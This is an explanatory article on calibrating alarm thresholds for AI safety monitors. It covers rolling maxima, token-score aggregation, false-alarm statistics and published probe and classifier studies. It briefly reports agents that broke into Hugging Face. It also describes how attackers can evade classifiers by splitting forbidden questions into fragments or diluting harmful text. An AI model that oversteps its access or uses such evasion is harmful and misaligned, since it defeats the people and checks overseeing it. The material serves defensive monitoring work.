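# Setting alarm thresholds for deployed AI systems from the highest recent risk scores

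## What is monitored and how a rolling threshold works

Organisations that run an AI system usually keep monitoring it after release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes this work as collecting and analysing data from a running system to determine whether it still behaves as expected. The review adds that the usual software measures, such as response time and error counts, can look normal while the system's answers become less safe. A common remedy is a *risk score*, a number that a monitor gives to a piece of the system's activity, with higher scores for more suspect activity. The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set value, called the *threshold*.

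The alarm threshold can be a constant that the operator chooses before launch, or it can follow recent scores. In the second case, the monitor takes the highest score from a recent window, say the last thousand conversations, and raises an alarm whenever a new conversation scores higher. That highest recent score is called the *rolling maximum*, and the monitor recomputes it as each new score arrives.

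### Where the scores come from

A *scored unit* is the piece of activity that receives one score and can cause one alarm. It may be a single reply, a whole conversation, or a task carried out by an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools).

Many scores come from a text classifier, a model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used a classifier called Llama Guard to score, turn by turn, conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful replies. The score was the probability that Llama Guard gave to the label "safe". A lower probability means higher risk, so subtracting it from one gives a risk score.

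Using a large language model as the classifier adds a cost to every request, and can double the bill if the classifier is as capable as the model it monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper source of scores, the *activation probe*. This is a small model that takes the monitored model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it already computes while producing an answer, and reduces them to one score per prompt. Google DeepMind now runs such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were nearly as accurate as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

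Operators can also have a general-purpose language model, called a judge, do the scoring from written instructions. *MOSS* (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the American retailer Target, where OpenAI's o3 model rates product recommendations from 1 to 10 for relevance. This system is for shopping, not safety, but the method is the same. A threshold that suits one judge may be wrong for another. On roughly the same 420 human-labelled pairs of products, the best cut-off was 3 for o3, 2 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5 for the older Mixtral model.

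Finally, a score can summarise many units at once. Every four hours, Target's system computes the share of sampled recommendations that fall at or below the cut-off. In one run of 1,773 pairs, that share was 28.4%. A safety team can likewise use a daily failure rate as its score, which gives one number and at most one alarm per day.

Systems respond to alarms in very different ways. In Kramár and colleagues' setup, a high probe score triggers a mitigation instead of the normal reply. Schirmer and colleagues list halting the output, passing the case to a stronger checker and calling in a human reviewer. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) pauses a long-running agent session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The response largely determines how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. Target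 deployed a version of its judge's prompt that ranked pairs less accurately on the benchmark, partly because it cut the share of pairs flagged there from 24.1% to 20.3% and reduced alerts to a number that the people reading them could handle.

### The rule

An alarm based on a good risk score may still work poorly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) audited probes on four targets and found that choices such as the unit and the calibration changed the verdict suggested by ranking accuracy alone. So it helps to write down the alarm rule separately from the score.

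Let x(t) be the score of the t-th unit and n the *window length*, the number of past scores that the threshold depends on. The threshold for unit t is

M(t) = max{ x(t−1), x(t−2), …, x(t−n) }

and the monitor raises an alarm at t if, and only if, x(t) > M(t).

Three details are easy to get wrong in code. The window must exclude the new score, because no number can exceed a maximum that includes it. The new score must be strictly higher than that maximum, so a tie raises no alarm. If a judge scores in whole numbers up to 10, a single 10 therefore prevents any further alarm until it leaves the window. The first n scores cannot raise an alarm, since the window is still filling. Target's drift check similarly raises no alarm until its oldest record is three days old. After each comparison, the new score enters the window and the oldest one leaves, whether or not there was an alarm.

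### A dozen scores by hand

This example uses twelve invented scores on a scale from 0 to 100, in order of arrival: 12, 31, 18, 22, 15, 58, 24, 45, 19, 27, 16, 33. With n = 5, the first five scores fill the window, and comparisons begin with the sixth.

| Unit t | Previous five scores | Threshold M(t) | New score x(t) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12, 31, 18, 22, 15 | 31 | 58 | yes |
| 7 | 31, 18, 22, 15, 58 | 58 | 24 | no |
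| 8 | 18, 22, 15, 58, 24 | 58 | 45 | no |
| 9 | 22, 15, 58, 24, 45 | 58 | 19 | no |
| 10 | 15, 58, 24, 45, 19 | 58 | 27 | no |
| 11 | 58, 24, 45, 19, 27 | 58 | 16 | no |
| 12 | 24, 45, 19, 27, 16 | 45 | 33 | no |

The sixth score, 58, raises the only alarm. It then enters the window and lifts the threshold from 31 to 58 for the next five comparisons. At the twelfth unit the 58 has left the window, and the threshold falls to 45. The eighth unit's score of 45 would have raised an alarm two steps earlier, but it raises none because the 58 is still in the window. The rule is therefore least sensitive right after an alarm, which is a drawback.

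The same dozen scores can serve to define the terms by which people judge such a rule.

The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless scored units that raise an alarm. If all twelve units were harmless, the rule raised one false alarm in seven comparisons, about 14%. If the sixth unit was a real attack, it raised no false alarms across the other six. The alarms are the same in both cases, so the rate can't be calculated from the scores without knowing which units were harmless.

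*Detection delay* is the number of scores, or the time, between a real rise in risk and the first alarm after it. Suppose an attacker arrives with the fourth unit and the first two attempts score only 22 and 15. An alarm at the sixth unit then has a delay of two scores. If the attacker instead arrives with the eighth unit, the dozen ends without an alarm and the delay is still growing. Published figures can differ in how they treat this second case. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the average fraction of a sequence that has gone by at the alarm. They average only over the unsafe sequences that their monitor caught, so a missed attack does not lengthen the delay but does lower a separate figure, the share of unsafe sequences detected. A monitor can do better on one figure and worse on the other. In their tests on mathematical reasoning, a single fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions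 after about half the steps, while a more elaborate statistical monitor caught more of them but much later.

*Drift* is a change over time in the distribution of scores, whether or not the real risk has changed. Suppose that after the twelfth unit, the company behind the judge replaces the underlying model, which raises every score by 20 points. A harmless unit that would have scored 28 now scores 48, exceeds the threshold of 45 and raises an alarm. Nesen and colleagues list this kind of silent replacement as one of two long-term threats to their system. The other is a slow decline in scores as upstream data or user behaviour changes.

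An operator who finds the maximum too high a threshold can instead use the k-th highest score in the window. This threshold is a *rolling quantile*. A *quantile* is a value that a given share of a set of numbers does not exceed. In the window before the twelfth unit, the scores from highest to lowest are 45, 27, 24, 19 and 16. Four of the five are at or below 27, so 27 is the 80% quantile under one common convention, and the maximum is the 100% quantile. With k = 2, the same twelve scores produce three alarms, at the sixth, eighth and twelfth units.

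Scores are *exchangeable* when their joint distribution is the same in any order, so each is equally likely to be the highest. If the first six scores are exchangeable, the 58 is equally likely to appear in any position, so a harmless new score exceeds the five before it one time in six, ignoring ties. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from one deck are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Live traffic can easily break exchangeability, for instance when an attacker sends many similar requests in a row or when drift makes later scores tend to be higher.

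### Why an operator would want such a rule

A rolling maximum is attractive because it needs no *labels* (past cases that somebody has sorted into harmful and harmless) and can start as soon as it has n scores. Many published alternatives start from labels. Schirmer and colleagues need a labelled calibration set that is exchangeable with live traffic. *ReAP* (2026), a method for spotting robot failures as they develop, derives its thresholds from held-out runs in which the robot succeeded. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a technique that supplements a small set of true labels with synthetic ones. Labels may also come too late to help. *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems* (Baier and Dragiev, 2021) gives the example of a payment provider that predicts which customers will fail to pay and learns only weeks later whether the prediction was right.

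The rule also needs no model of how the scores behave, because it uses only their order. If all twelve scores in the example were squared or replaced by their logarithms, the alarm would still fall only on the sixth unit. Target's drift check, by contrast, depends on the size of the scores. It warns when a run's mean relevance score drops at least 1.5 points below the average of the past seven days, and 1.5 points may not mean the same thing on two judges' scales.

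The figure of 1.5 also illustrates the third attraction, which is that nobody has to pick the threshold by hand. Nesen and colleagues describe their warning levels as initial heuristics chosen by operators, and have not yet measured delay and false alerts prospectively. Baier and Dragiev suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it as alerts prove false, which works but takes reviewers' time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), calibrates the systems it compares to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Somebody still has to choose that rate, but a rate is easier to discuss than a score.

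Two of these advantages are limited. The operator no longer has to pick a threshold but still has to pick n, which affects both false alarms and delay. The rule runs without labels, but checking whether its alarms are right requires them, because an alarm shows only that a score is the highest of the last n + 1, not how much danger there is.

Late alarms are also a problem. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, on July 11–13, and OpenAI did not find evidence linking them to the attack until July 20, about a week later. Under the monitoring guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), organisations should set targets for the mean time to detection, in proportion to the system's risks, and recalibrate thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes. A rolling maximum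 recalibrates with every score, but it is less clear whether this meets the guideline's purpose, since the threshold will adapt to a gradual rise in real risk as readily as to a new judge.

No AI developer appears to publish a plain rolling maximum as its alarm rule, so the evidence has to come from similar methods, which differ mainly in what they compare a new score with. Schirmer and colleagues use a threshold that stays constant after calibration, as does *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which covers agents that retrieve documents and call tools. The thresholds in *ReAP* vary during a robot's run, but they come from a *frozen reference*, a fixed set of past scores from a period judged normal. Baier and Dragiev compare a rolling window of the last n requests with the model's training data. Target's system is probably the most similar, because it compares each run with a rolling baseline of the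 previous seven days, or roughly 42 runs, although it uses their weighted average rather than their maximum. Even for these methods, most of the figures come from offline data. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production.

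## Deciding what gets one score

In the example, each of the twelve units had a single score, but real monitors rarely provide that. A classifier that reads a reply as the model writes it scores every *token*, the word fragment that a language model reads and writes, so one reply can have hundreds of scores. A monitor of an agent may score every step. The operator has to reduce these *raw scores* to one number for each unit before computing a rolling maximum.

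The unit that gets one score usually depends on what happens when an alarm goes off. The natural unit is the reply if an alarm blocks a reply, and the whole task if it pauses an agent. When harm appears only over several turns, the unit has to be the conversation, and the operator must decide when to treat it as finished because conversations have no clear end.

### Four ways to combine raw scores

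Let s(1), …, s(m) be the raw scores of a unit with m tokens or steps. Four rules cover most of what monitors do:

- The *maximum* is the highest raw score.
- The *mean* is the sum of the raw scores divided by m.
- The *highest rolling mean* averages every run of w consecutive raw scores and keeps the highest average.
- *Exponential smoothing* computes e(j) = α·s(j) + (1 − α)·e(j − 1), starting from e(0) = 0, and keeps the highest e(j). With α = 0.5, each raw score counts half as much as the one after it.

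The table applies them to four invented texts. Every token scores 0.05 except those in the description.

| Text | Maximum | Mean | Highest mean of ten | Smoothing, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 200 tokens, one stray token at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Harmful, 200 tokens, three in a row at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.063 | 0.305 | 0.79 |
| Harmful, 200 tokens, twenty in a row at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
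| Harmful, 20,000 tokens, twenty in a row at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The maximum catches harm of any length, but here a single stray token makes it rank the harmless text above all three harmful ones. That token barely affects the mean, but the mean measures the harmful share of the text, so a passage that clearly raises it in a 200-token text barely changes it in a 20,000-token one. The other two rules rank all four texts correctly. A mean of ten tokens greatly lowers the score of the three-token case, while smoothing with α = 0.5 keeps that score high but also gives the stray token a score of 0.50.

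Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) faced the same trade-off in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a guard that scores replies token by token. A single threshold fired on isolated spikes, while a rule that required a long run of high scores could never fire on a very short harmful reply. They add that the second fault is hard to detect with ordinary benchmarks, because few contain many short harmful replies. Their guard stops a reply if one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or if two consecutive tokens both reach 0.70. An earlier guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has only the two-token condition.

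How much averaging is safe therefore depends on how many tokens the harmful content spans. *PGuard* (2026), another token-level guard, is based on the observation that safety risks usually show across phrases or passages rather than in isolated tokens. This favours short averages, though the observation holds less well for a one-word answer to a dangerous question.

None of the four rules can detect harm that doesn't show up in any raw score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes reconstruction attacks, in which the attacker splits a forbidden question into fragments, scatters them across, for example, the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble the question. Each fragment looks innocent, so even the highest fragment score is low. The remedy is a classifier that reads each fragment in the context of the whole exchange, not a better way of combining the scores.

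### How false alarms compound

Longer units also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. Suppose a harmless unit contains m independent opportunities for a false alarm, each with probability p. All of them pass quietly with probability (1 − p)^m, so the unit raises at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% per step interrupts 40.1% of harmless ten-step tasks (1 − 0.95^10) and 92.3% of harmless fifty-step tasks.

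Steps of the same task are seldom independent. A harmless security audit, for example, may look suspicious from beginning to end, which concentrates the false alarms in a few tasks. Without independence, a unit of m steps, each with a false-alarm rate of p, has a false-alarm rate between p and the smaller of mp and 1. The rate is at least p because an alarm on any one step is an alarm on the unit. It can't exceed mp because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For ten steps at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%, which is too wide to plan with, so the operator has to measure the rate on whole units.

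If replies have 500 tokens and an operator accepts false alarms on 0.1% of replies, the formula allows a false alarm rate of only about two in a million per token, assuming tokens are independent. Checking larger pieces of text leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks a streamed reply in chunks of 200 tokens by default. A 2,000-token reply then has ten checks, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check becomes at most 1% per reply. Larger chunks make the user wait longer before seeing anything.

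The same arithmetic shows why averaging over a few neighboring tokens helps so much with long texts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stray high score, independently of the rest, the maximum is falsely high on 2% of 200-token texts and 86% of 20,000-token texts. A rule that requires two such tokens in a row gives a false alarm on about 0.02% of the longer texts. Real stray scores tend to cluster, so the true gain is smaller.

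The window for a rolling maximum must therefore hold one score per unit, here a task, rather than one per step. If the window holds 999 step scores and all steps are exchangeable, each new harmless step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the maximum. A task of fifty steps has fifty such chances, so about 5% of harmless tasks raise an alarm. The window also covers only about twenty tasks, and one unusual task can fill fifty of its places. If the window instead holds 999 task scores and tasks are exchangeable, one harmless task in a thousand raises an alarm.

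Long tasks can still raise more than their share of false alarms. Suppose 90% of tasks have ten steps and 10% have 200, all step scores are exchangeable, and a task's score is its maximum. Every step is then equally likely to have the highest score. Long tasks contain 20 of every 29 steps, so they raise about 69% of the false alarms. If that is a problem, the operator can keep separate windows for short and long tasks, or combine step scores in a way that grows less with task length.

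A monitor that acts before a unit is complete should fix the threshold when the unit starts and compare the running score with it at each step. When the unit ends, the monitor should add the unit's highest running score to the window once. It will then raise an alarm during a unit if and only if the completed unit's score exceeds the threshold. If the monitor stops a unit early, it adds the score the unit had at that point, which may be lower than the unit would have reached.

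### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The most detailed public comparison of these rules is Kramár and colleagues' January 2026 study of probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. The team trained most probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of ordinary code.

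One study compared the plain mean and exponential smoothing with three rules that learn which tokens matter. An *attention probe* takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, with weights that depend on the activations. *MultiMax* has several scoring heads, keeps the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results. The third rule, which the study selected for further experiments, takes this weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest one.

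| Rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Exponential smoothing, then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest weighted mean of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

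On short attacks, the rules differ by less than seven percentage points. On long ones, the two rules that average over the whole prompt miss nearly all the attacks, as in the invented 20,000-token text, because a 100-token request makes up only about one nine-thousandth of a prompt this long. The rules that take the highest single-token score, or the highest average over a very short span, find almost all the attacks but raise many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe overtriggers on long prompts, but in their own results it raises no false alarms and misses most attacks.

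The threshold is part of the problem. The team chose each threshold using validation sets of short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and then applied it to prompts of a very different length. A rolling maximum has the same weakness when its window contains mostly short units.

The selected rule is a reasonable compromise, though not clearly the best option. Its 1.23% false-alarm rate is based on about ten false alarms among 812 harmless prompts. It missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Exponential smoothing missed only 5.41% and 14.15% of these, respectively, but flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A more elaborate probe, found by an automated search, did about as well overall as the selected rule.

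Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges only the prompts whose probe scores are neither clearly high nor clearly low. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. They write that their findings "informed" the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't say which rule Google deployed. The study also covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how the rules behave on a reply that is still being generated.

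### Anthropic's classifiers for streamed replies

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for prompts and another for replies, using examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. At each token, the reply classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

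Stopping a reply at the first threshold crossing amounts to scoring it by its maximum, since later harmless tokens can't undo the decision. Sharma and colleagues built this into training by replacing the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far. This improved performance but could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributed to learning, so they began with the ordinary estimates and moved gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

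The refusal rates depended heavily on the version:

- The prototype that outside testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.
- A later version, with rules for the same range of weapons, had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on that traffic.
- A version with rules for chemical weapons only raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about nineteen conversations.

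The team set the thresholds for the last version by trying combinations for the two classifiers while limiting the false positive rate of the whole system. This limit accounts for false positives adding up, since a harmless exchange can trigger either classifier at any token.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adds smoothing. Its first stage is a probe on Claude's activations. During training, the Anthropic team averaged the probe's raw outputs over 16 consecutive tokens so that one token with a spuriously high activation would not flag a whole exchange. In deployment they use exponential smoothing, which stores one number instead of the last 16. They tested other window sizes at a fixed refusal rate on public conversations. Attacks succeeded least often at around 16 tokens, and more often with no smoothing or much longer averages.

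The new method also gives the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. A harmful reply often has a harmless opening, but the label "harmful" applies to the whole reply. With this weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In the reported tests, the weighting combined with smoothing gave better protection than the running-maximum training of 2025.

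When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second classifier, and the final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where its verdicts did not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

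The Anthropic team's comparison of that 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025 overstates the improvement. The older figure was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, under a different set of rules. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. The final design's main gains were in cost and resistance to attack. These refusal rates may also be higher than the false alarm rates, since some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

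A cascade like this complicates a rolling maximum because escalated exchanges have a combined score, the others have only a probe score, and the two scores are on different scales. A single window should hold either the probe scores of all exchanges or only the combined scores of escalated ones.

Google and Anthropic took different routes to similar methods, which average scores over ten or sixteen tokens and base the alarm on the highest average. Both were looking for detailed technical help with attacks or weapons, which usually takes more than a few words. For that kind of harm, the maximum of short averages is the best-supported starting point. An operator who must also catch one-line answers should add a separate rule for single very high scores, as Lenin and colleagues do. In either case, the written alarm policy should state the unit and the combining rule, as the audit in *From Probe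 Scores to Alarm Policies* also stresses.

### Probabilities or log-odds

Classifiers often report probabilities that pile up near 0 or 1. The *log-odds* of a probability p, also called the *logit*, spreads them out:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.999 has 6.9 and 0.9999 has 9.2. Converting exact scores from probabilities to log-odds doesn't change which one is the rolling maximum, because the conversion preserves their order. The choice of scale matters when a computer rounds the scores or when the monitor averages them.

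Rounding can erase the differences that a rolling maximum depends on. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. Two very different scores can then tie, and the alarm doesn't go off for a tie. To avoid this, the operator should save the log-odds before the software converts them to probabilities.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities can reverse the ranking of two texts. If one text has two tokens that score 0.999 and 0.5, and another has two tokens that both score 0.9, the first has a lower mean probability (0.75 versus 0.90) but higher mean log-odds (3.5 versus 2.2). Log-odds give more weight to very confident scores, which is often desirable, and the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages log-odds.

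Confident harmless scores also get extra weight. If half the tokens in a 16-token window score 0.9 and the other half score 0.000001, the mean probability is 0.45, but the mean log-odds correspond to a probability of only 0.003. An attacker could exploit this by mixing harmful text with very innocent text. Raising all log-odds below −5 to −5 before averaging increases the result to about 0.2.

Log-odds can also convert a rule with two thresholds into one score for the window. The thresholds of 0.975 and 0.70 in HaloGuard 2.0 have log-odds of 3.66 and 0.85, a difference of about 2.82. If z(j) is the log-odds for token j, each token's value is the larger of z(j) − 2.82 and the lower of z(j − 1) and z(j). The window's score is the highest of these values. Apart from rounding, it reaches 0.85 exactly when the original rule fires, and a rolling maximum of recent scores can replace 0.85 as the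 threshold.

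## How often the threshold is crossed by chance

Once every unit has a single score, an operator can work out how many alarms harmless traffic will cause. The calculation applies to any monitor and any distribution of scores, as long as the units are harmless, their scores are exchangeable and no two scores are equal.

Put the new score together with the n scores in the window. One of these n + 1 scores is the highest, and exchangeability makes every position equally likely to hold it. The new score therefore exceeds the rolling maximum with probability

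1 / (n + 1)

A rolling quantile works in much the same way. The new score exceeds the k-th highest of the previous n if fewer than k of them are above it, which means that it ranks among the top k of all n + 1. Every rank is equally likely, so the probability is

k / (n + 1)

With a window of n = 999 scores, the rolling maximum gives one false alarm per thousand harmless units. A service that scores a million units a day would get about 1,000 false alarms daily, or 5,000 with the fifth-highest score as the threshold. With the rolling maximum, reducing false alarms to ten a day requires a window of 99,999 scores.

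A better classifier does not reduce the false alarm rate, which depends only on n and k. It may catch more harmful units by scoring them further above harmless ones, but one of any thousand harmless units will still have the highest score.

### Ties and rank-based p-values

Ties lower the rate, because the rule requires a strictly higher score. Li (2022), in *On the recent-k-record of discrete random variables*, studies how a new value ranks against a fixed number of values before it when ties can occur. For independent scores, his formula gives the probability of an alarm as the sum, over every possible score v, of

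P(score = v) × P(score < v)^n

Suppose a judge gives a score of 10 to 2% of harmless replies, a score of 9 to 3% and a score of 8 to 5%. With n = 99, the false alarm rate is 0.29% instead of 1%. With n = 999, the window almost always contains a 10, so the monitor practically never raises an alarm, even for a real attack.

The same ranking argument can give each unit a number instead of a yes or no. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates define it in their textbook on conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from the ranks of past scores. In the notation used here, the *p-value* of a new score in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is

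p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

In the earlier example with a window of five, the score of 58 had no equal or higher score before it, so its p-value is 1/6. The final score of 33 had one, so its p-value is 2/6. Raising an alarm when p ≤ k/(n + 1) is the same as raising one when a score is above the k-th highest score. The p-value is useful because it means the same thing for two judges with different scales, but it can never fall below 1/(n + 1). It is also not the probability that the unit is harmless.

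An operator who starts from a target rate α has to round α(n + 1) down to get k, because k must be a whole number. With α = 1% and n = 250, α(n + 1) is 2.51, so k is 2 and the actual rate is 0.80%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets an alarm for robots by ranking the highest score of each successful episode. It notes that the false alarm probability is at most the target and less than 1/(n + 1) below it. If α(n + 1) is below 1, even the maximum score is too low a threshold, and the operator needs more scores.

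The formula predicts false alarm rates well when its assumptions hold. In *RankShift*, Ahmed (2026) scored stretches of computer logs by how far their mix of event types differed from a harmless reference, and raised an alert when the p-value was at or below a requested rate. At a requested 5%, the observed false alarm rates were 4.1%, 3.8% and 4.6% on three public log collections. At 1%, they were 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.8%. However, Ahmed split the harmless data at random into reference, calibration and test groups, which makes the scores close to exchangeable. Live traffic comes in order and may fit this assumption less well. False alarm rates also don't measure detection. At a requested 1%, the alerts caught every anomaly in one collection, 49% in another and only 2.4% in the third.

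### The rate for one particular threshold

The rate of 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the windows an operator might have collected. The threshold from any one window may be unusually high or low. This matters most with a frozen reference, because the operator keeps the same threshold for weeks.

To see how much the rate can vary, assume that the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. For each score, let u be the probability that a fresh harmless score exceeds it. A tenth of all scores lie in the top tenth of the distribution, a fifth in the top fifth and so on, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n scores has the smallest u. Call this value q. It is the false alarm rate of a threshold at the maximum, and it is above x only if all n values of u are above x:

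P(q > x) = (1 − x)^n

When the threshold is the k-th highest score, q is the k-th smallest of n such values, so it follows the *Beta distribution*, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n − k + 1. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average found above.

For the maximum of 999 scores and a million harmless units a day, the calculation gives the following spread.

| Chance of a higher rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
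|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.005% | 51 |
| 50% | 0.069% | 694 |
| 37% | 0.100% (the average) | 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.299% | 2,994 |

Two operators with identical monitors and traffic could freeze their thresholds on different days and, by chance alone, get alarm counts that differ by a factor of fifty. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution of alarm rates, while the tail determines how often an operator draws an unlucky sample.

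A simulation in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) shows the same instability. Its first sample of 59 runs had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples of the same size had a higher one. This implies that a single new run would exceed 45 with a probability of about 0.45%, roughly a quarter of the average of 1/60. Someone who set the threshold at that first maximum would have had an alarm that went off unusually rarely, and could not have known this from the 59 runs alone.

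#### An upper bound and a minimum sample

An operator who needs more than an average can ask for a rate that the threshold will stay under with 95% confidence. For the maximum, set (1 − x)^n equal to 0.05 and solve:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is about three times the average rate. At n = 999, the upper bound is 0.299% (last row of the table).

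Turning the formula round gives the smallest usable sample. To certify a false alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the operator needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% rate with 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the minimum is 59 independent harmless units. The minimum rises to 299 for a 1% rate and 2,995 for a 0.1% rate. Engineers call this calculation Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) uses it to calculate how many measurements a contaminated site needs, and lists the same 59 and 299. It also states that a threshold below the maximum varies less from sample to sample but needs more data. Using the second-highest score as the threshold, for instance, raises the minimum for a 5% rate from 59 to 93.

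These minimums are small compared with the traffic of a chat service, but they can be hard to meet for agents, where one unit may be a whole task that somebody has to confirm as harmless. One of the four tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless units for setting the threshold. Even a 10% rate needs 29, so the audit set no threshold for that test. A threshold set anyway would have raised no alarms on the harmless test data, which could easily be mistaken for success. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* also stresses that having enough harmless units doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything.

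#### What counts as an independent unit

The result for the average rate requires only that the scores be exchangeable, but the 3/n bound requires them to be independent. With exchangeability alone, an operator can use Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. The chance that the rate is more than three times its average is then at most one third, rather than about 5%, and the bound with 95% confidence rises from 3/n to 20/(n + 1).

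The most common way to lose independence is to count several scores from the same source. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, works out the cost for data that comes in groups, such as pupils in classrooms or, here, replies to the same user. For large samples with m scores per group, the variance of the rate at a given quantile is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent scores. The number ρ is a correlation, but not of the scores themselves. It measures how strongly members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Noonan constructs pairs of scores with zero correlation that still raise the variance by 44% at the 90% quantile.

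In one experiment, about 1,000 rows of text sampled as whole documents were equivalent to about 621 independent rows for a threshold at the 95% quantile, and to only 217 at the median. The formula holds for a fixed quantile and many groups, so it does not directly apply to the maximum of a window. In the extreme case, where an operator has 200 scores from 50 tasks and the four scores for each task are always identical, the maximum is effectively that of 50 scores. The 95% bound on the false alarm rate is then 5.8% instead of 1.5%, and the sample falls short of the minimum of 59 independent scores.

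### Waiting for a false alarm

A frozen threshold and a rolling one have the same average false alarm rate at the first comparison. After that they behave very differently.

Suppose an operator freezes the threshold at the maximum of n harmless scores, and m more harmless units arrive. None of them raises an alarm if the highest of all n + m scores is among the first n, which has probability

n / (n + m)

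The chance of at least one false alarm in m new units is one half when m = n, so the median wait for the first false alarm is n units. The mean wait is infinite because it equals the sum of n/(n + m) over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which grows without limit. This happens because the threshold is occasionally so high that new scores hardly ever reach it. One wait in ten is longer than 9n units, and one in a hundred is longer than 99n. A long period without alarms after freezing a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the traffic is safe, or even that the monitor works.

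A cluster of early alarms is weak evidence too. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of such counts for a fixed threshold and a finite number of new cases, and its result applies directly here. With n = 999, the next 999 harmless units raise one alarm on average. They raise at least j alarms if the j highest of all 1,998 scores are new ones, and the probability of this is about (1/2)^j for small j. Five or more alarms therefore occur about 3% of the time. An operator who assumed that the alarm rate was exactly one in a thousand would put the chance at 0.4% and might wrongly conclude that something had changed.

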